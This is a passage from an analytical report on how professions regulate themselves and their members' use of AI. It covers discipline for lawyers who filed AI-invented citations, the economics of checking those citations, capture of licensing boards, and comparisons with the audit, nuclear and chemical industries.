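Dishonesty made both suspensions more serious, so it is harder to tell what penalty incompetence alone would have brought. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers and found that serious consequences were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted their errors. Smaller errors may also be easier to admit, so candour may not explain the whole difference. Still, the California court has treated poor checking as incompetence in its own right. In February 2026 it approved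 agreed discipline for a Los Angeles lawyer whose appeal briefs contained AI-invented quotations. It found that he had failed to act competently through recklessness and gross negligence, according to Konnath (2026), in *Calif. Atty Agrees To Discipline From State Bar Over AI Errors*.

### How long discipline takes

Enforcement lag is hard to measure exactly because published summaries often omit the date of the breach. For the 2023 cases, the lag can be no longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and enforcement, since nobody could have misused it earlier. The table combines dates from Vaquill's tracker with three cases from the California State Bar Court's general discipline list, *May 2026 Disposition Hearing Public Report* (2026).

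| Matter | Measured from | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* fine | ChatGPT's release | June 2023 | Under 7 months |
| Crabill suspension | ChatGPT's release | November 2023 | Under 12 months |
| Nebraska lawyer's temporary suspension, reported by local television | Court referral, March 2026 | April 2026 | At most 6 weeks |
| Two California settlements | Formal charges, January 2026 | May 2026 | 3½ and 4 months |
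| California case decided after a trial | Formal charges, February 2025 | May 2026 | 14½ months |

If AI changes materially every six months to a year, the Colorado suspension has a pace ratio below 1 to 2. Discipline can therefore be quick when the breach is plain and the lawyer settles. California's contested case took far longer, at 14½ months, not counting the investigation before the charges.

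Court penalties can also be slow. In an Oregon appeal, the opposing lawyers pointed out invented cases in April 2025. The lawyer responsible did not address them until judges asked in November, and the court ordered him to pay $10,000 in March 2026. Difficulty establishing the facts does not explain the delay, because checking whether a case exists takes minutes.

### Did guidance change conduct?

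The American Bar Association published its opinion in July 2024, and the number of lawyer cases went from 14 that year to 207 the next. That looks like a failure of guidance, but the count depends on three things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with false material × share that courts detect and discuss

If lawyers made five times as many AI-assisted filings in 2025 and courts caught three times as large a share of the faulty ones, cases would rise 15-fold without lawyers becoming any more careless. If AI-assisted filings only tripled and the share of faulty ones caught doubled, cases would rise sixfold. For cases to rise 15-fold, the share of AI-assisted filings that were faulty would then have to be about two and a half times as large.

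AI use has grown. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses, but Proving It Is Another Matter* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. Detection has very probably improved too, because judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for.

In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, the software company Clio reports about 955 documented cases among some 40 million American court cases since January 2023, or roughly one in 42,000. This is not an error rate for AI, because many of the 40 million cases involved no AI and the 955 include only errors that were discovered.

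To calculate a useful rate, researchers would need to know how many of lawyers' filings relied on AI and how many of those contained false citations, including the ones nobody challenged. A court could estimate the second number by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. If it found ten faulty briefs in 1,000, the true share would probably lie between 0.5 and 1.8 percent. It would also need a sample from before ChatGPT, because lawyers made citation errors then too. The number of AI-assisted filings is harder to establish. One detector flagged between 10 and 98 percent of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings, so asking lawyers in confidence may work better.

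People who represent themselves are a crude comparison group for lawyers, because professional guidance does not apply to them. If the guidance had greatly improved lawyers' conduct, lawyers' share of the cases should have fallen, unless their use of AI had grown faster than other people's. In Langham's figures, that share was 40 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in the first seven months of 2026. These figures show no sign of a large effect, although they could easily hide a small one. A better test would compare states that issued guidance early, such as California, with states that waited, such as Alabama.

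Sanctions have not always changed the behaviour of the lawyers who received them. A federal judge in Colorado fined a lawyer in 2025 over a filing with nearly 30 defective citations, and again in 2026 for misdescribing a case in another brief. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case each, including one whom judges criticised in four cases within 30 days. That lawyer may have filed some of the briefs before the first criticism, so those four cases are weaker evidence that sanctions fail to change behaviour.

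### When checking pays

A lawyer who cared only about money would check a brief if the expected penalty for not checking were greater than the cost:

chance of detection > cost of checking ÷ penalty

Suppose, for illustration, that checking 20 citations takes 80 minutes and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so the check costs $400. If the penalty is a $5,000 fine, checking is worth the cost when the chance of detection is above 8 percent. If the penalty is a suspension that costs the lawyer $100,000 in lost income and clients, that threshold falls to 0.4 percent.

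They also assume that detection always leads to a penalty. In Vaquill's count, only 27 percent of lawyer entries recorded a payment, and the median payment was $3,000. The table uses those two figures with the same $400 check and adds an invented chance of suspension.

| What happens after detection | Average penalty | Checking pays if the chance of detection is above |
|---|---|---|
| A certain $5,000 fine | $5,000 | 8% |
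| A certain suspension costing $100,000 | $100,000 | 0.4% |
| 27% chance of paying $3,000 | $810 | 49% |
| The same, plus a 1% chance of suspension | $1,810 | 22% |
| The same, plus a 5% chance of suspension | $5,810 | 7% |

The average is higher than the medians in these rows, because a few very large awards raise an average but barely affect a median. A published opinion naming the lawyer may also cost more in lost business than the fine. But the comparison suggests that typical fines alone are a weak deterrent, and that even a small risk to the licence matters a great deal. This supports professional discipline, provided lawyers believe the risk is real.

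Better AI could weaken the incentive to check citations, because an unchecked brief leads to a penalty only if it contains an error. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks and verified more than 8,000 citations. About 25 percent were false in the earlier GPT-3.5 models, 1.23 percent in the best version of GPT-4o and 6.57 percent in GPT-5.1. If errors occur independently, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one false citation is 74 percent at GPT-5.1's rate and 22 percent at GPT-4o's.

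Courts would therefore have to catch 11 percent of faulty briefs written with the worse model, and 36 percent of those written with the better one, to make a $400 check worthwhile, assuming every lawyer caught is fined $5,000. Lawyers have less reason to check as their tools improve, even though the remaining errors may be just as damaging. Newer models also put more citations in each document, which makes checking more expensive.

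Free tools could reduce the cost of checking considerably. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers a service that checks whether a cited case exists. If that check cost $50 and the fine were $5,000, it would be worth doing whenever the chance of detection was above 1 percent. But Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the service does not check whether the case supports the argument. That limit is becoming more important. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), a federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often involves false quotations, which are harder to discover than invented cases.

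Penalties do not deter a lawyer who does not know that AI invents cases. Pfefferkorn found many cases in which the lawyer had not understood this. Judge Xavier Rodriguez, who also teaches continuing education, told Bloomberg Law that lawyers wanted more guidance than they were getting (*Lawyers Caught Misusing AI Fuel Emerging Legal Education Sector*). Training should help such lawyers more than larger fines would. More training is unlikely to be enough for lawyers who know the risk but skip checking to save time.

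### Errors that nobody complains about

False citations get caught because an opponent has a reason to look for them and a judge reads the same brief. Most professional work has no comparable outside check. If AI misses a restrictive covenant in a lease, the client may not find out for years, and a patient may never learn that a doctor sent a message containing a mistake.

American authorities publicly discipline well under 1 percent of lawyers and of doctors in a typical year. A low rate could mean that few members are incompetent or that the authorities seldom find those who are. The two professions' rates are also hard to compare, because a criminal conviction, a stolen client payment and a botched operation can each count as one case.

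Ordinary discipline often follows misconduct that leaves records. In recent California cases reported in the Daily Journal (2026), one lawyer was recommended for disbarment after a felony conviction, and another lost his licence after admitting 16 counts of misconduct, several for failing to keep the required balance in a client account. A regulator can prove such breaches from court files and bank statements, without judging the quality of the lawyer's work.

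Older research on medicine suggests that systems which wait for complaints miss many cases of negligence. Localio and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, identified 280 hospital patients in New York who had been injured by negligent care. Only eight filed a malpractice claim. Malpractice claims differ from complaints to a licensing board, but both depend on the patient recognising the error and deciding to act.

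Colleagues are better placed to notice. In a survey of American physicians, 17 percent knew of an impaired or incompetent colleague, and a third of those had not reported that colleague (DesRoches et al., 2010, *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues*).

Complaints can still help prevent further harm. *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark and colleagues, 2013) found that 3 percent of Australia's doctors accounted for 49 percent of complaints. A regulator could review a doctor's work closely after the second or third complaint instead of waiting for a disaster, but this would come too late for the first patients who complained.

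AI makes this weakness worse, because its mistakes are often well written. The UK's General Medical Council has received few complaints about AI, which may mean that AI rarely causes harm or that patients cannot tell when it has. To find out which, a regulator would have to review a random sample of AI-assisted work that nobody had complained about.

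## Whose interests do self-regulators serve?

Reviewing a random sample of members' AI-assisted work would not cost much. If each file took a reviewer two hours at $300 an hour, 500 files would cost $300,000, or $30 for each of 10,000 members. But members would be paying someone to find their mistakes, and in many professions the people who would have to approve the programme are also members.

### Why small groups get the rules they want

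The standard explanation of capture dates from 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A profession needs the state to forbid outsiders to compete with it. Stigler thought an industry would often prefer this protection to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would claim a share of it. The paper made the theory famous, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that it never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

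Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson to explain why clients, who far outnumber professionals, don't use their votes to stop rules that benefit the profession at their expense. ProMarket (2021) summarises the argument: a compact group of producers can organise more easily than scattered consumers. Suppose a profession with 2,000 members and a million clients persuades the state to ban a cheaper alternative to its work. If the ban raises the average client's bill by $10 a year, each member gains up to $5,000 a year. Members will gladly pay $200 each in dues to keep the ban, but few clients will spend even an hour finding out that it exists.

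Stigler's own evidence on licensing was thin. He expected larger and more urban occupations to win political support more easily and so to obtain licences earlier. All nine statistically significant results fit that prediction, but more than half of the results were not significant. In 1960, members of licensed professions earned an average of $8,741 a year, compared with $5,768 in unlicensed ones, though licensing may itself have raised earnings. More usefully, Stigler found that members of licensed professions were less likely to work for businesses, which have the money and the motive to oppose a licence that makes their staff more expensive. This is consistent with what happened to software engineers, most of whom are employees and whose licence never caught on.

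According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts the theory for trucking and occupational licensing but sees problems with it as a general rule. From the 1970s, for example, American regulation turned towards health, safety and the environment, often against the wishes of the industries concerned.

### Who sits on licensing boards

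In *Foxes at the Henhouse*, Vanderbilt University law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth (2017) counted 1,790 state licensing boards in the United States and read the statutes that set their membership. On 1,515 of them, or 85 percent, the law gave a majority to practising professionals licensed by the board itself. On 1,239 boards, a single type of licensee had the majority. About 78 percent of all the boards had explicit power to make rules.

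Allensworth also read minutes from more than 80 boards and found that practitioners often had more control than the statutes gave them. Seats for members of the public were disproportionately vacant. Maine's radiologic technology board should have had nine members, four of them licensees, but five vacancies left it with four members, three of them licensees. New Jersey's court reporting board was meant to have six members but sometimes made decisions with two, both licensees. Some statutes also limit what lay members can do. In South Carolina, the lay member of the dental board may not vote on licensing examinations. The minutes cover only about 5 percent of boards, so they are better evidence that these things happen than of how often they do.

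The count leaves out state bar associations. Allensworth told Legal Talk Network that lawyers control their own regulation even more than other professions do, because other professions work under practice acts written by legislatures.

A board full of practitioners could still act in the public interest. To see whether boards did, Allensworth spent four years attending meetings in Tennessee and interviewed more than 180 people across 28 professions for her book *The Licensing Racket*. She told Freakonomics Radio that discipline is weak for two reasons. One is that licence fees pay the salaries of a board's investigators, and the doctors on a medical board want to keep fees low for other doctors, so the board often hears cases with little information.

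The other is sympathy. At the first hearing Allensworth attended, the board returned the licence of a doctor who had traded drugs for sex with 11 patients. The board spent much of the discussion on how to require a chaperone without letting patients know anything was wrong. None of the members knew the doctor or had a stake in the outcome, so Allensworth resists calling the problem corruption. Most were physicians, and they saw someone who had started out much like them. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn’t Work* quotes her description of board members as "primed to see the humanity in their fallen colleagues".

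When Tennessee's medical board had evidence of sexual misconduct, it let two-thirds of the doctors involved keep their licences, according to a review of the book by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The share was similar for fraud and reckless prescribing. If a board is this forgiving of deliberate abuse, it seems unlikely to act firmly against a doctor who approved an AI-written message too quickly.

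### Lenient with members, strict with outsiders

The same boards can be very strict about who else may do the work. Tennessee's board for alarm contractors was ten times more likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed practice than on one about quality or safety. Medical boards restrict what nurse practitioners can do on the grounds that patients deserve the best possible care. Yet Allensworth heard board members argue that a doctor with a bad record should keep practising because any doctor is better than none.

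If this pattern holds for technology, professional bodies should tolerate products that make their members money and oppose those that let outsiders replace them. Suppliers can make these bodies more tolerant. Allensworth argues that Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid OxyContin, managed to loosen prescribing standards partly because medical regulators depended on the drug industry for money and advice. AI vendors already offer lawyers summaries of their ethical duties, and a professional body without technical staff could come to depend on vendors in a similar way.

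So far, though, the legal profession's guidance on AI gives mixed evidence of leniency. California's ethics committee softened its draft duty to check AI output after consulting the profession, but the milder version was also more workable. Billing is a better test, because lawyers who charge by the hour lose income when AI does the work faster. The New York State Bar Association told its members not to bill for time saved by AI or spent learning a new AI tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. Rhode Island's court gave similar advice. A body that served only its members' financial interests would not have written these guidelines. But the guidelines are advisory, and a client billed for two hours cannot easily tell that the work took one.

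The evidence that professions are strict with outsiders is much stronger, because it includes court records.

### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

The best-known case concerns teeth whitening in North Carolina. The state's dental board had six dentists elected by other dentists, one hygienist and one consumer. Dentists began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 people without a dental licence were doing it for less. Dentists complained to the board. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion, published by FindLaw, most of these complaints were about low prices and few mentioned possible harm. Eight of the ten people who served on the board in the relevant period had earned substantial fees from whitening.

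Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering teeth-whitening providers and manufacturers to stop, often with a warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. It also suggested that shopping malls consider evicting whitening kiosks. The state's dental statute did not mention whitening, and the board never made a formal rule on it, which an independent state commission would have had to approve. The letters drove the cheaper providers out of the market.

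The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, filed a complaint against the board in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three in February 2015. The Court held that a board controlled by people who compete in the market it regulates is immune from federal competition law only if the state actively supervises it. Having the power to intervene does not count as supervision if the state doesn't use it. The supervisor cannot be a competitor, must review the substance of the decision, and must have the power to veto or change it.

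The ruling came about nine years after the first letters. It also left states an easy way to keep protectionist rules, since a state that openly approves such a rule keeps its immunity.

### Legal software and telemedicine

The North Carolina State Bar warned in a brief that a decision against the dentists could weaken state bars' power over unlicensed legal practice, according to ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board*. The bar was then in a dispute with LegalZoom, a company whose website turns customers' answers to a set of questions into documents such as wills. The bar had cleared LegalZoom to operate in 2003, the ABA Journal reports, but had been fighting the company since 2008.

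Two court decisions helped LegalZoom. Bloomberg BNA's *LegalZoom Fought the North Carolina Bar and LegalZoom Won* recounts that South Carolina's Supreme Court accepted the company's argument that its forms resembled those government agencies already put online. The dental ruling then encouraged LegalZoom to bring a $10.5 million competition claim against the North Carolina bar.

LegalZoom and the North Carolina State Bar settled in October 2015. The terms, set out in North Carolina Superior Court's *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. North Carolina State Bar* (2015), let LegalZoom keep selling its documents if a lawyer licensed in the state had reviewed every template. The company had to let customers see the template or finished document before paying, and tell them that a form was no substitute for a lawyer's advice. It could not disclaim liability or make customers sue in another state. In 2016, the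 legislature voted unanimously to put several of these conditions into a statute, according to ABA Journal's *Online interactive legal documents would be legal in North Carolina*.

These conditions address real risks, and the bar could have proposed them in 2008. If AI changes materially every six months to a year, the eight years between the start of the bar's campaign and the statute would give a pace ratio of between 8 and 16 for AI. A lawyer can use a new tool while the profession is still writing guidance on it, but an outside provider may run out of money or leave the state before a court decides that it was entitled to operate there.

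Doctors had a similar dispute. The Texas Medical Board required doctors to meet patients in person before treating them remotely, which stopped Teladoc, a telemedicine company, from offering cheap appointments to patients in remote areas. Teladoc sued in April 2015, and a federal court temporarily blocked the rule a month later, according to a chronology in the American Bar Association's *North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission*. The Texas legislature removed the requirement in 2017. Teladoc used licensed doctors, so the board was protecting an established way of practising as well as the profession's boundaries.

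### Are chatbots practising law?

A lawyer can review a form-filling website's fixed templates in advance, but a chatbot will draft almost anything, including a lawsuit that a lawyer has advised against. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes one of the first cases on whether such drafting makes the AI company liable for practising law without a licence. The insurer Nippon Life alleges that a woman who had settled a disability claim turned to ChatGPT after her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen it.

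Nippon Life had to defend two lawsuits that a woman brought with ChatGPT's help. In March 2026 it sued OpenAI, seeking $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and an order that OpenAI stop practising law, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*. The case was still pending in October. It relies on an Illinois statute from the mid-1800s that bars unlicensed people from practising law. Illinois also has a 1917 statute aimed at corporations, but neither law was written with software in mind.

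An insurer brought this case because it had paid for lawyers to fight claims it considered baseless, whereas capture theory would predict that a bar association would bring it. A broad ruling in the insurer's favour would also hurt people with good claims who cannot afford a lawyer. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people representing themselves.

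In *North Carolina HB 436* (2016), a letter about the LegalZoom bill, the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice advised limiting the practice of law to activities that require specialised legal skill, so that whoever offers them implicitly claims to be competent, and that involve a relationship of trust or reliance between client and provider. Under this test, a website selling blank forms is probably not practising law. The answer is less clear for chatbots, because some users clearly rely on them for advice about their own cases. A test written to protect competition could therefore restrict some AI products.

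### Utah and Arizona change the rules

Most American states allow only lawyers to own shares in law firms. The rule is meant to keep investors from influencing legal advice, but it also makes it hard for a technology company to combine software and lawyers in one business. The supreme courts of Utah and Arizona relaxed it in August 2020. Utah opened a "sandbox" in which approved businesses can offer, under supervision, legal services that the ordinary rules would prohibit, including services from software or people who are not lawyers. Arizona abolished the ownership rule, effective January 2021, and began licensing firms with outside owners. Each of these firms needs a lawyer responsible for compliance.

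Because the courts control lawyers' rules, neither reform needed the profession to vote against its own monopoly. *Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom et al., 2022), an early study, found no sign of substantial harm to consumers in either state, and found lawyers still central to most of the new businesses. But Utah monitored its providers mainly through their own reports and customers' complaints, which are likely to miss bad advice that customers didn't recognise. Opening up ownership also doesn't guarantee help for people without lawyers, since investors seek the best returns and injury claims were already profitable.

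Other states have been more hesitant. Colorado's legislature took up a bill on nonlawyer ownership in 2026. Members of the committee that advises the Colorado Supreme Court discussed how it might affect consumers, access to justice, and the court's own authority over lawyers.

### Auditors lose control after Enron

Sometimes the state goes further and takes powers back from a profession. American audit firms had reviewed one another's quality controls since 1977 under a programme run by their professional body. A Public Oversight Board watched the programme, but the profession funded the board. When the board planned special reviews of auditors' independence in 2000, the professional body refused to pay for them.

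The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and another $27 million from other services, so refusing to approve the accounts would have risked losing a very valuable client. The rival firm Deloitte had been peer reviewing Andersen, and its favourable result came out weeks after the bankruptcy.

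Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, less than eight months after Enron failed. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. Only two of the board's five members may be certified accountants, and audited companies pay for most of its work through a compulsory fee. The Act also banned auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients. Congress acted quickly after Enron, but congressional staff had recommended federal control of auditing standards in 1976. Most of the delay came from waiting for a disaster large enough to overcome the profession's resistance.

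There is reasonable evidence that inspections improved audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the American board could inspect with auditors in countries that refused to allow inspections. Those the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to surprises in companies' earnings after inspections began, a sign that investors trusted the figures more.

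Oversight did not make audits reliable. In 2024 inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39 percent of the audits they reviewed, down from 46 percent a year earlier. Many of those audits were chosen because they looked risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But peer review had rarely produced public findings like these, and without them nobody outside the firms could have known how common the problems were.

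### Legal services in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the Law Society both represented and regulated solicitors, and it handled complaints so badly that a government-appointed commissioner fined it in 2006. The government had already asked David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the system in July 2003. The Legal Services Act followed in October 2007, though no single scandal prompted it. The Act required professional bodies to separate regulation from representation, created an independent ombudsman for complaints, and set up the Legal Services Board, with a lay chair and a lay majority, to oversee the regulators. It also allowed non-lawyers to own law firms.

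The new oversight board received its full powers in January 2010, six and a half years after the review began, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority licensed its first firms with outside owners in 2012. Although the government had a large majority and had planned the reform, it took longer than Congress took to respond to Enron, partly because it built several new institutions and consulted the profession at each stage.

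The benefit to clients is harder to show. In 2016 the UK's competition authority concluded that the market still worked poorly for individuals and small businesses, because they struggled to compare prices and quality. In 2023 the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed with more than £60 million of client money missing. A review commissioned by the Legal Services Board found that the solicitors' regulator had not acted effectively before the collapse. The Board, as an outside overseer, did not prevent the failure, but it had the failure investigated and published the findings, which a purely professional body would have had less reason to do.

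The reforms may have made the solicitors' regulator more open to new technology. In May 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, an AI-driven firm that helps businesses recover small debts. The system needs the client's approval for each step, and named solicitors remain accountable. It does not propose case law, where false citations would be most likely. LegalZoom spent years in court to obtain similar terms.

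### Do outsiders regulate better?

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in the dental case raises two objections to replacing practitioners on regulatory boards. A dental board full of accountants would not favour dentists, but it would know little about dentistry. Alito also pointed out that regulators can be captured in many ways, and that critics had accused the FTC of being captured.

The expertise objection is serious, but a regulator can get expert advice without giving experts a majority. In the UK, misconduct cases against doctors are heard by a panel of three, usually including one physician, whose members have training and written guidelines. Allensworth and a colleague compared about five years of cases from the UK and Tennessee and found that the UK panels were considerably more likely to end a doctor's career for sexual misconduct or overprescribing. Allensworth cautions that the two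 health systems differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the panels. Practitioners also have less of an advantage over outsiders on AI than on most subjects, because few lawyers or doctors know how often a language model fails.

The audit board shows that Alito's second objection is right too. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the board leaked its confidential inspection plans to KPMG, one of the firms it inspected. Some of those involved had moved to KPMG or hoped to. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the resulting charges. Independent regulators need experts, who can usually earn the most in the industry being regulated. Still, prosecutors treated the leak as a crime, while a profession can legally hold a majority on the board that regulates it.

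Another reply is that some restrictions protect people. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a lawsuit by the parents of a woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication and in effect practised medicine without a licence. No court has ruled on the claim. But stopping such a drug too quickly can be fatal, and many patients would not know that.

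Evidence on whether licences improve quality comes mostly from simpler work. The Institute for Justice's *Prior Research Findings* reviewed four studies of occupations such as florists and barbers, and three suggested that licensing had no effect. The institute campaigns against licensing, but its florist experiment was fair because judges scored arrangements without knowing the study's purpose. Customers can recognise a bad bouquet more easily than bad surgery, so the result is weak evidence about licensing surgeons. Allensworth would keep licences for work that is dangerous and needs professional judgement, such as medicine and law.

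### Telling protective rules from self-serving ones

Motives are hard to prove, and the dental board's members may have believed they were protecting patients. Examining the rule is more productive. A protective rule responds to a documented harm, restricts no more than it has to, and applies to members who create the same risk. It is also more credible if the people who gain from it did not decide on it alone. The table applies these tests to four restrictions.

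| Restriction | Evidence of harm | A narrower alternative | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters against cheap teeth whitening | Few complaints mentioned harm | Hygiene and safety rules | A board on which most members had sold whitening |
| Texas's in-person requirement | Plausible for some conditions | The same standard of care online, with limits on risky prescribing | A board with a majority of physicians |
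| Conditions on legal-form websites | Customers may misunderstand a form | These conditions are the narrower alternative | The bar and LegalZoom, then the legislature |
| Florida's proposed limits on AI agents | Plausible, and varies by task | Allow a task once agents do it reliably under a lawyer's supervision | Lawyers |

Florida's proposal is the hardest to judge. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reported in December on a draft advisory opinion from the Florida Bar. Under the draft, AI agents should never take depositions (interviews of witnesses under oath), negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. A lawyer who handed a deposition to an agent today would put the client's case at serious risk. The proposal would also bind the bar's own members, some of whom would profit from letting agents do this work.

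But a limit of "never" applies no matter how well the agents perform. If an agent eventually negotiated small claims better than most junior lawyers, the limit would keep clients paying for a lawyer's time and getting a worse result. The Florida Bar could guard against this by committing to test agents and junior lawyers on the same tasks every year, and by asking people outside the profession to judge the results.

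## When have industry codes worked?

Companies in the same industry sometimes adopt a shared code of conduct, usually through a trade association or a body they set up. AI companies' pledges resemble these codes more than they resemble professional rules, and researchers have measured the effects of a few of these codes.

### Nuclear peer inspection

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. President Carter's panel on the accident had recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* puts INPO's membership at 27. The commission, which licenses the plants, stresses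 how unusual it was for an industry to give its own organization so much authority over individual companies.

INPO sends a team of experienced operators, some on loan from other companies, to each plant about every two years. The team watches how people work, compares it with standards the industry helped write, and reports to the company's chief executive. INPO then grades the plant. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists tough language, numerical grades and confidentiality among the reasons it works. Staff probably speak more openly to inspectors when their answers won't appear in the press, but confidentiality prevents the public from checking whether INPO grades fairly.

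Other chief executives do see the results. In a closed session every year, INPO shows them a ranking of the plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance rates. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Owners have another reason to watch one another because federal liability law makes them share the cost of a very large accident at anyone's plant.

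The main study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the executives' belief that another serious accident anywhere could ruin all of them. Rees considered INPO a surprising success, but also described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member, and that the NRC then inspected and in one case ordered a shutdown.

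Peer pressure sometimes failed without the regulator. INPO had criticised operations at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years before the NRC shut it down in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. The owner's top executives left the following year, after INPO sent the company a scathing report on its recovery plans.

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. The average reactor produced about 56 percent of its maximum output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one in 2000, with most of the drop before 1990. Wolak and Taylor, who compared risk regulation in nuclear power and finance, credit INPO's monitoring and incentives with part of the industry's success.

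Other changes could also explain the improvement. The NRC tightened its own rules after the accident, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. In the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running. Output rose more than twice as much in the 1990s as in the 1980s, so competition probably explains part of the later gain. It cannot explain the earlier fall in shutdowns, which came while INPO and the NRC were both pressing for improvement. Because every operator joined INPO, researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

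Output and shutdowns are also imperfect measures of safety. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught the damage.

Part of INPO's work has since become law. According to a National Academies report, the NRC considered stricter regulation in the early 1980s while the companies took the initiative on training. The NRC largely left training to INPO until 1990, when a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had required binding rules. The NRC issued those rules in 1993.

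### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's best-known code, Responsible Care, also followed a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls suggested that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

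The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. A company had to reduce waste continually, for example, but could choose how and by how much. King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could have counted. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association did not expel anyone for falling short.

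To find out whether members became cleaner, King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 of those companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and the other chemical companies served as the comparison group. The pollution data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal programme that requires factories to report their emissions of listed chemicals. Because a pound of arsenic does far more damage than a pound of rubbing alcohol, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the size of accidental spill that companies must report:

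toxicity-weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ reporting threshold in pounds)

The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so one pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

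Companies that joined were larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same line of business. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. A second analysis, which controlled for fixed differences between companies, found no significant effect of membership. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so an association that looked only at its members could have reported impressive progress, but the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably did not cause it.

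Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticise this study for not properly accounting for why companies join. If companies that find pollution hard to reduce are more likely to sign up, the code will look worse than it is. The second analysis avoids this problem but depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead predicted membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants. For instance, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join without directly affecting emissions at the owner's plant in Louisiana. They still found no sign that joining reduced pollution on average, and some evidence that joining increased it.

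The same two economists reached a more favourable result on accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Their main estimate is that participation prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 percent reduction. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, a reduction of about 15 percent from the same base. The true effect is therefore very uncertain, though both methods suggest a benefit.

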